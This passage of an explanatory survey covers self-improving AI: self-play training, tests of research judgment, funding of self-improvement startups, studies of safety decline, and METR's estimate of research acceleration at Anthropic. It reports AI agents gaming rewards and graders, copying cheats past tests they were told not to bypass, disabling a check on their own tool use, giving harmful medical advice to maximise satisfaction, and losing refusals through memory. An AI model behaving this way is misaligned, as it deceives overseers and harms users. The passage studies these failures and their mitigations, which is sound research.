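| 1 | 79% | 71% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 49.1 |
| 4 | Not given | 42% | 46.5 |

Accuracy fell partly because the Challenger's questions became harder, as intended. The Solver from the first round got 59% of that round's questions right but only 47% of those from the third.

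The model improved until the third round, when Gemini rated about half its labels wrong, and then got worse. A much smaller model peaked after the first round, with 71% of its labels correct, so the method evidently doesn't break down at a fixed error rate. Huang and colleagues suspect that wrong labels are only part of the cause, and that a model trained only on its own output also loses variety and amplifies its biases. When they used one model for both roles, its score fell from the second round onwards, and by round three only a third of its labels were correct.

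Still, R-Zero works surprisingly well until its gains stop. Training the same model on human-labelled problems raised its mathematics average only about a point more than R-Zero did. Using R-Zero before training on the human-labelled problems also helped, with the model scoring 2.35 points higher than one trained on those problems alone.

### Whether the gains continue

Later results are mixed. Chen and colleagues find in their survey that self-play works remarkably well where a program can verify the answers, as in formal theorem proving. But they describe a systematic study in which training collapsed by default when the selection of training problems failed or the reward no longer matched reality. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) lists several studies in which gains stalled or reversed over many rounds. One of these studies attributes the plateau to a problem generator that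 had learned to hack its reward.

R-Zero rewards its Challenger for writing questions that split the Solver's answers evenly. The answers may split because a question is hard, but also because it is ambiguous or has no answer, so the Challenger can receive as much reward for bad questions as for good ones. R-Zero's filter removes some bad questions by discarding those with the least agreement, but it keeps badly posed questions that split the answers evenly.

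Researchers have tried two ways to fix this. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) repairs invalid questions and compares training on the repaired set with training on the originals. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) instead rewards the Challenger for questions on which different solvers disagree, including one solver from another model family. This method beat R-Zero by an average of 1.3 points on three mathematics benchmarks. The gain is modest and came after only one extra round of training for the Challenger, so it is weak evidence about whether the improved version would avoid the later decline.

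In the most ambitious experiment, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) replaced the huge collections of human text normally used for a language model's initial training. A generator writes programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. A learner practises predicting the sequences of symbols these programs produce, and the generator earns reward for sequences at the edge of the learner's ability.

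Neither part trained on natural data, yet the learner got better at predicting it, and its error fell predictably as the researchers used more computing power. This is good evidence that self-made data can teach something general, and that the supply doesn't have to run out as quickly as R-Zero's did. Cowsik and colleagues call the result an initial proof of concept, and a model with lower prediction error is still far from being a useful assistant.

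Other researchers have extended self-set tasks beyond mathematics and code. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains models to reason about images without giving them any images. A proposer invents a picture and questions about it, a coder writes a program that draws the picture, and a solver answers the questions. This improved the models' reasoning on a wide range of benchmarks that involve images. In *Agent0* (2025), one agent writes a curriculum for another that can use tools. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents on questions they set themselves, and these agents match or beat strong baselines trained on curated questions and answers. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a learned judge to the Challenger and Solver to handle tasks that have no checkable answer. Huang and colleagues considered such tasks, including creative writing, a significant hurdle for their own method. However, models can learn to exploit a judge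 that is itself a neural network, which is partly why Zhao and colleagues chose Python.

### How much the AI decides

Zhao and colleagues write that the learner generates its own tasks and goals, without an external supervisor defining them in advance. This is true of the individual problems, but people had already decided a good deal before any of these systems wrote one.

| System | What the AI chooses | What people fixed |
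|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Programs and inputs | Coding as the subject, Python as the checker, three types of problem, the reward |
| R-Zero | Mathematics questions | The subject, the voting rule, the accepted range of agreement, the reward |
| MM-Zero | Pictures and questions about them | Images drawn by code, the three roles |
| Cowsik and colleagues | Programs that produce training sequences | The machine that runs them, prediction as the task, the generator's aim |

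R-Zero's instructions describe the Challenger as an expert setter of competition problems and ask for a question that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve.

Absolute Zero has more tasks to draw on, because the number of possible Python programs is practically unlimited. But its checker restricts what the model can practise. Zhao and colleagues excluded programs that involve chance, because their output varies from run to run and a simple comparison can't show whether an answer is correct. They expect later versions to include such programs, and they suggest letting a model learn how to turn its own proposals into valid problems and taking feedback from the web or the real world. Each of these steps would give the AI some of the decisions that people make now.

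People also decide when to stop training. R-Zero rewards its Solver for agreeing with its own majority answers, so the Solver could become steadily more consistent while getting worse at mathematics. Huang and colleagues discovered the decline because they tested the model on benchmarks written by people, whereas a system that judged itself only by its own reward might have continued training.

So these systems are open-ended only within a subject. None of them could switch from mathematics to chemistry on its own. The theoretical case for open-endedness is about AI that keeps making discoveries people haven't made, and higher scores on existing benchmarks are weak evidence that a system can do this.

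Commercial training also still relies heavily on people. According to *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (2026), by the blogger invertedpassion, the leading AI companies buy thousands of practice environments. A human expert designs the setting, task and success criteria for each one, although AI agents increasingly help.

Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, thinks that a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the smaller tasks itself. Schlak (2026) reports in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, an article for the German magazine Der Spiegel, that in June 2026 Yang thought existing models couldn't do this and that people still decided which part of the code an AI should improve. Yang considers verification the real gap, because an AI that can't tell whether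 its work is good may get stuck after the first loop of self-improvement. R-Zero, which checks its own work by voting, completed three loops.

### Choosing the next step in research

Setting a problem of the right difficulty is much easier than deciding what a research project should do next. Anthropic tested the second skill using records of sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing.

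The company picked 129 moments at which the researcher had sent the session off course. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal was better than what the researcher did. It preferred the proposal from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

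With 129 moments, each percentage could easily be off by about eight points in either direction. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

More importantly, Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher was known to have gone wrong. In the same test on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

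We can combine the two results to get a rough idea of what they imply. Suppose researchers go astray at a fraction *f* of such moments, and that a model wins 64% of those and 20% of the rest. It would be as good as the researcher overall only if

0.64 × *f* + 0.20 × (1 − *f*) = 0.5

which gives *f* ≈ 0.68. Researchers would have to go astray about two-thirds of the time before replacing their choices with the model's broke even. Most moments presumably fall somewhere between a clear detour and a strong move, so this isn't an estimate of Claude's actual ability. But it shows how little a 64% win rate on selected mistakes says about who should be in charge. It fits better with using the model as a second opinion, provided that the researcher can recognize when its suggestion is better.

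Another weakness is that the judge knew where the researcher's path had led but had to imagine where the model's suggestion would have gone. That probably helps the models when the researcher's path went badly and hurts them when it went well, so the true gap may be smaller than the measured one between 64% and 20%. People had also chosen the problem in both sets, so the test measures judgment about the next step, which Anthropic considers an early signal of research ability, but not judgment about which problems deserve work. Owen (2026), in the Epoch AI report *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers no, based on early evidence from a new test called InnovationEval.

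### Companies founded on self-improving AI

Investors are betting that these limits are temporary. *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), an October article from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that more than $3 billion was invested in self-improving AI over six months, and more than $5 billion since the start of the year. Ineffable Intelligence, the company of AlphaGo researcher David Silver, raised $1.1 billion in its first round. The article adds that no company had yet fully automated the self-improvement loop.

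Recursive Superintelligence, or Recursive, has the most open-ended ambition. Its founders include Richard Socher, Tim Rocktäschel and Jeff Clune, and several of its staff worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine. In its launch statement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company promises superintelligence through "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". Schlak reports that the founders want an AI that poses its own research questions, solves them and learns from each round. In GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, one of the company's investors describes the first goal as a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs" that would begin with the science of AI.

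The company's published results are more conventional. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses what it learned to choose the next experiment. The system set records on three benchmarks, two for training small language models and one for speeding up the code that runs on AI chips. It works "for a target objective", so its work is task-anchored improvement, much like that of the agents that speed up training scripts.

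Discovery Loop gives people a more explicit role, since they would choose the field in which the AI chooses its experiments. Jeff Dean left his post as Google's chief scientist to found it with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. In *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop*, Dean says the plan is to automate the experimental loop, first for machine learning, with the founders as their own first customers. He believes the approach can later help with nearly all of the fourteen NAE Grand Challenges, a list of engineering problems that people drew up. According to *Discovery Loop*, a page by Radical Ventures, one of the lead investors, the AI will propose and run thousands of experiments in parallel, and the founders "will direct these systems" towards the physical world after that.

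The wider industry also works roughly this way now. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that people still select research goals, validate results and oversee the computing infrastructure. Clune expects further refinement of existing solutions to overcome the remaining obstacles, and told Schlak there was about a 10% chance of a self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five.

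## Experiments on whether safe behaviour survives self-improvement

AI systems that improve themselves often become less safe. In controlled studies since 2025, they have become more likely to carry out harmful requests, share private information and break the rules of a task. This has happened both when people chose the tasks and when the AI wrote them, and it is still unclear which reduces safety more.

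### Four routes to a decline in safety

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) separately tested four things that an agent can change: its model's weights, its memory of earlier tasks, its tools, and its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). In most tests, they sent the agent harmful requests before and after it had improved, and counted how often it refused or answered safely.

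The first route was tested on four models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model writes and solves its own coding problems. All four became less safe. In longer runs, safety fell gradually over 200 training steps, even though the practice problems contained nothing openly harmful. An agent that had learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures stopped refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing websites.

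Memory had a larger effect. A coding agent worked on SWE-bench tasks for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped, while its weights stayed the same. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code. When it could see its notes, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

For the workflow route, Shao and colleagues let a program search for the best way to organize a model's work on coding problems. It settled on three separate attempts followed by a step that picks one of them. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although nothing about this arrangement looks dangerous. Simple arithmetic may explain most of the drop. If each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time and the last step prefers any answer to a refusal, the system refuses only when all three attempts do:

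0.363<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.048

That is close to the observed 5.6%. The match may be partly luck, because three attempts by one model are not really independent, but it shows how a system can become less safe without its model becoming more willing to do harm.

The danger with tools is that an agent writes one for a harmless job and reuses it where it isn't safe. This happened in 65.5% of cases on average across eight leading models. The figure doesn't show that safety declined, because an agent that wrote the same tool from scratch might make the same mistake. Agents were also very bad at spotting malicious code hidden in software projects they considered adopting as tools.

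Shao and colleagues then tried some simple fixes. They gave the model extra safety training, told the memory agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules, and added safety instructions for the other two.

| Route | What the figure measures | Before | After | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (Absolute Zero, 7 billion parameters) | Safe answers to harmful requests | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
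| Memory | Refusals of malicious coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Refusals of malicious coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Tools (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals to adopt malicious software | No comparison | 7.3% | 69.0% |

None of the three that declined returned to its starting level.

### A satisfaction score that rewards bad advice

In another test, the agents had a memory of past customers and an instruction that defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 out of 100. The medical agent's memory showed that people disliked being sent to hospital for what turned out to be nothing. When a user wrote that they had been shot in the chest, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro advised rest and steady breathing. It explained that recommending the emergency room had succeeded only 1% of the time.

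Across such cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 acted against the interests of the user or the business more than 60% of the time when they had the memory, and never without it. Shao and colleagues wrote these memories by hand to contain a misleading pattern, so the rate doesn't measure how often real agents would form such memories. They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which an agent built up its own memory. The agent behaved well until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which its safety fell sharply within a few rounds.

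People had set satisfaction as the agent's target, and the agent pursued it as instructed. The mistake was to use satisfaction as a measure of good medical advice or good service.

### Harmless experience and lasting habits

Later studies looked more closely at why memory has this effect. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents gather experience only from harmless web and household tasks. All seven models they tested then carried out more harmful tasks. To check whether longer prompts were the cause, they replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. These are the shares of harmful web tasks that the agents carried out:

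| Model | No experience | Stored experience | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The agents' safety therefore depended on the content of their experience rather than its length. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent learns from memories of finished tasks how to proceed but not when to stop. Retrieving more of these memories made the agents less safe.

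Some of this decline in measured safety reflects a gain in ability. In 39% of the household cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from safe to unsafe, the stored experience mainly helped it produce output in the right format. The agent was counted as safe before because it was failing at the harmful task. Before-and-after tests generally have this problem, since an agent that gets better at everything will also get better at doing harm unless it refuses more often.

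*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could rewrite their instructions, memory or tools with otherwise identical agents that could not. Both worked as personal assistants for a fictional user whose emails, health records and finances filled 89 files. The self-improving agents completed more of the later tasks (47.2% against 35.7%), but they also failed 43.9% of the safety tests, while the fixed agents failed none. One self-improving agent, for example, wrote a tool that removed private details only when asked.

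The gap between 43.9% and zero exaggerates the effect, because Das and colleagues searched for cases in which the improving agent failed and the fixed one didn't. Across all 3,435 versions of the tests they tried, the improving agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and the fixed agents 833 times (24%). This comparison is fairer, though these tests also came from a search for failures.

Agents that interact with malicious users can save harmful skills. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for saving reusable skills. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 combinations later caused harm in a new session. Usefulness on harmless tasks rose in 15 of the 21, so a developer who looked only at performance would often have considered saving skills a success.

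### Ways to prevent the decline

The most promising fix protects the parts of a model that produce refusals. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) first measured how much two self-training methods, one of them Absolute Zero, reduced refusals. Three small models refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests before training and about 70% to 75% after 500 training steps.

They then looked for the internal features that lead a model to refuse, and found that these made up less than 2% of the total. When they switched the features off in one model, its refusal rate fell from 96% to 49%, while changing randomly chosen features had no consistent effect. This is good evidence that they had found the right ones. During self-training they penalized any change in these features:

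training objective = task improvement − λ × drift in the safety features

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, the models still refused more than 95% of harmful requests and gained about as much ability as they did without it. Using a separate model to score the safety of their answers was less effective at keeping them safe and reduced their gains in ability.

Liu, Fu and Ho give λ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, so it's unclear which setting produced the main results. At the higher setting, they report that refusals of harmless requests stayed below 18%, which could still be a serious drawback. The largest model they tested had only 9 billion parameters. The method also protects a behavior that researchers already know how to measure, so it may not help with a danger that nobody has thought to test for.

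Other fixes also have drawbacks. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues stored examples of refusals alongside successful tasks, their agents became safer but refused more harmless requests. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before the agent acts. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 55% of the harmful outputs that came from tools, because an agent's reasoning can look harmless when the flaw is in a tool the agent wrote earlier.

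### How cheating spreads between agents

Reward hacking is a more direct threat to task-anchored improvement, since it corrupts the score used to guide the process. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the agent that disabled the check on its own tool use found that trick by itself. But self-improving systems often keep successful work where later agents can read it, so a trick found by one agent can spread to many others.

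Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code around the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task. An agent cheated if it got past the faulty test anyway. Agents in teams could also read what their teammates had submitted. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and these results for it come from several of them:

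| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Vaid suggests that agents treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission to cheat, and a simpler experiment supports this. When agents working alone were told only that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, even though they had no earlier cheat to copy. Among agents working in teams with an empty record and no such message, 4 of 68 cheated. But seeing a cheat also shows an agent how to pass a test that honest code always fails, which may be why some agents copied even rejected cheats.

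A chat warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came early. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when nobody had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it. In networks of 256 agents that could each see six neighbors' work, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread, and 30% of agents were cheating three rounds after the first copies appeared. Warnings kept this to 12%.

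It is less clear how long the habit lasts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on the next problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. None of the agents changed their weights, so these experiments don't show what would happen if a system trained its successor on the accepted cheats.

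The results also vary a lot between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and always used programming problems with a faulty test, so the 94% is not an estimate of how often ordinary teams of agents cheat.

### A simulated mathematics conference

Google DeepMind saw cheating spread among AI agents without having introduced it deliberately. The company had 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro work on 71 mathematical problems as if at a research conference (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*). The agents could post on a public board, message each other and read every accepted proof in a shared library. The company instructed them not to cheat and warned them that the system would detect it.

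In the first hour, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one of them found a flaw in the software that graded the proofs. Other agents learned the trick from the library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved.

Most of the agents never noticed. Of the 38 that did, 24 objected and 14 cheated, including 5 that had hesitated at first. Those 5 had an incentive to give in because each problem went to whoever submitted first, so while honest agents spent time on proofs, cheating agents took the remaining problems. Some also saw that cheating submissions were accepted and concluded that the warning in their instructions was a bluff.

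The agents that objected wrote to their peers, boycotted the work and filed complaints through a channel they believed led to the organizers, but nobody was watching it. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers read the complaints afterwards, and the same behavior appeared in other runs. The agents could not remove a false proof or dispute a result themselves, but a person who read the first complaint might have stopped the cheating within minutes. The experiment had a target and rules set by people, but no monitoring.

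### How often models cheat

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cheating in tests of hacking ability, where models must find a hidden piece of text while staying within set limits. Every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates from 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each. When the institute asked models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

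Even a low rate matters in a loop that runs many times. Karpathy's autoresearch loop does about a hundred experiments a night. If an agent cheated in only 1% of them, independently, the chance of at least one cheat in a night would be

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63

At 12%, we would expect about twelve. A rate from one set of tests won't carry over exactly to another job, but whatever the rate, the loop makes the problem worse. It keeps changes that raise the score, so a successful cheat is more likely to survive than an average honest edit.

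### Tasks from people and tasks from the AI

People chose the agents' targets in most of these experiments, so the results are evidence against careless targets as much as against having no target. Even a carefully chosen target may not be enough to preserve safe behaviour. SWE-bench is a reasonable test of programming, but the agent that practised on it still lost much of its tendency to refuse malicious requests, because the benchmark does not reward refusing.

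There are reasons to expect extra risk when an AI writes its own tasks. *SCOPE* (2026), which describes a self-play method for open-ended questions, warns that the model might write tasks containing medical misinformation or stereotypes and then learn from them. The method's filters remove badly formed tasks but don't look for harmful ones. Safety screening doesn't fully solve the problem, since Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that an AI can write training data that passes the screening and still misaligns the model trained on it.

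However, training material that a model makes for itself can improve safety if that is its purpose. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), small models trained on material generated to target their own weaknesses did 17.1% better on one set of safety tests, and 12.3% better on another, than models trained on a human-labelled dataset. People had chosen safety as the goal, so this is evidence about the source of the training material and doesn't show what happens when a model chooses the goal.

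Shao and colleagues also found, in a side experiment with Absolute Zero, that supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate worked examples) reduced safety more than self-play did. But the two methods also train the model differently, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of who set the tasks.

A direct test would train two copies of one model by the same method for the same time, one on tasks that people wrote and the other on tasks it set itself. Researchers would then give both copies the same safety tests. This should take fairly little extra work, because the R-Zero experiments already compared self-set mathematics questions with human-labelled ones, but did not include the safety tests. A third copy that chose its own subject and measure of success would come closest to open-ended improvement, but none of the self-play systems tested so far can do that.

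## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research inside companies

Anthropic is probably improving its AI models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and help from AI is probably a large part of the reason. The estimate comes from METR, which had unusually good access to the company but could publish only a minority of its best evidence. The estimate is also observational, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI help from the effects of the people Anthropic hired, the chips it bought and the changes it made to its training methods over the same period.

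### What Anthropic reports about its own staff

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before Anthropic first released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers 80% conservative because its attribution method misses some of Claude's work and other software generated some of the remaining code.

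In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for four years and began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code rather than only suggest it. The timing makes AI the likely cause, but Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

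Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes are useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of labour, because it would probably never have assigned anyone to make them.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was about 4 times as much. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

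Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one literal reading of the 4x answer, in which AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood Research considers a speed-up of that size very unlikely.

METR had already criticized an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. In its review of the report, METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how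 much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

### Why faster work doesn't mean equally fast progress

If AI speeds up one part of a job, the other parts limit the overall gain. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*)

If writing code takes up half of an engineer's time and becomes 8 times as fast, the engineer works only about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time, the engineer would be twice as fast at most.

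Anthropic has run into the limit that Amdahl's law describes. Human code review became a bottleneck as Claude produced more code, and employees now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. But the law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, and at Anthropic the mix has changed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas.

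### METR's estimate of the pace of progress

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on computing power, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of released and unreleased models. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Their main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025.

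| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The range in the second row is probably a better guide to the uncertainty than the 95% interval. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the error in each model's score. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

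The figure drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR's overall judgment covers only well-specified tasks, and some members of the team disagreed with it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders can therefore argue about the index, but they have to take METR's word for the redacted evidence. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that the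 redactions made METR's work harder to check.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the assessment. It disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague reviewed this person's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. A company could double its research speed and use most of the gain for safety, and readers couldn't tell from the published figures.

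### Whether the pace has changed for good

A sudden jump can look like a lasting acceleration if there are few data points after it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks it is reasonable to conclude from the released models alone that Anthropic made one big step with Claude Mythos and then continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make this much less plausible and raise the estimate, which was about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model).

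A mixture of the two is also possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive than it is.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short blog posts, points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024. AI agents were too weak then to explain that acceleration. It coincided with the first reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's acceleration a year later could have come from the same change in training. OpenAI's scores kept rising at the faster rate, so an acceleration can last even if AI didn't cause it.

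METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI had become the main reason for the faster pace by October 2026. Its reasons for the second judgment are redacted, so the published evidence can't settle the disagreement.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes this estimate as tentative, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

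The guess matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research compares the actual pace with the pace it would expect if AI contributed little. Suppose progress is now 2 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would still have risen to 1.2, so AI has multiplied it by

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

On this reading, the observed pace has doubled but AI hasn't yet doubled it.

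METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power that goes into training models, does not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a different kind of computing power might, namely what researchers use to test ideas. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

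software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

Doubling both inputs doubles progress, but doubling only labour raises it by a factor of 2<sup>0.55</sup> ≈ 1.46, a 46% gain instead of 100%. Tadepalli uses this kind of reasoning to put AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

This depends on whether Anthropic expanded its research compute faster than before. Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives that it did, while Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes that only labour has accelerated. Anthropic could settle this by publishing its compute figures. Even then, people could disagree about how much credit AI deserves, since it would be indirectly responsible for experiments that the company paid for only because AI had made them worth running.

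People were still choosing the direction of the research. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life". If METR's estimate is roughly right, a company can speed up a great deal while AI works only on improvements that people specify. That weakens the argument that a developer has to let AI choose its own targets to keep up with rivals.

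### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than twice the research labour, and Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Capabilities depend on training compute and on software, meaning algorithms and model designs. Let *c* be the normal yearly growth from compute and *s* the normal yearly growth from software, both measured in doublings, so that they add up. If total growth doubles while *c* stays the same, software has to provide

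2(*c* + *s*) − *c* = *c* + 2*s*

That is 2 + *c*/*s* times its normal contribution. If compute and software normally contribute equally, as in Anthropic's example of a 9-fold yearly gain, software progress must triple. If software normally contributes twice as much as compute, software progress must be 2.5 times as fast as normal. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

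The next step goes from software progress to labour. Cotra assumes that labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally, so that

software progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute grows no faster than before, making software progress 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times as much labour, because the labour needed rises with the square of the speed-up.

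The last step allows for diminishing returns. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. In the past Anthropic could offset this by hiring, but its human workforce is still growing at roughly the old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help to sustain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the necessary speed-up after several months is perhaps 10 times, but calls the figure very uncertain.

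| Quantity | Estimated speed-up | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Software progress | 2 to 3 times | Training compute grows no faster than before |
| Research labour at first | 4 to 9 times | Labour and experimental compute matter equally, and experimental compute grows no faster than before |
| Research labour now | About 10 times | Ideas get harder to find, and hiring hasn't sped up to compensate |

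Cotra uses "tenfold speed-up" to mean that each researcher in effect gets ten days for every calendar day. This is better than having ten times as many researchers, who would duplicate work and have to coordinate.

The second step is the weakest. Tadepalli's argument suggests that Anthropic may have twice as much experimental compute as the old trend would have given it. If so, the labour required falls by half, to between 2 and 4.5 times. If instead labour matters only half as much as experimental compute, the labour required rises to between 8 and 27 times. Cotra's figures show what a doubling would require under simple assumptions, so they aren't separate evidence that it happened.

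Cotra notes that 10 times is close to the speedup Anthropic's staff reported in October, when they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. But that figure comes from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

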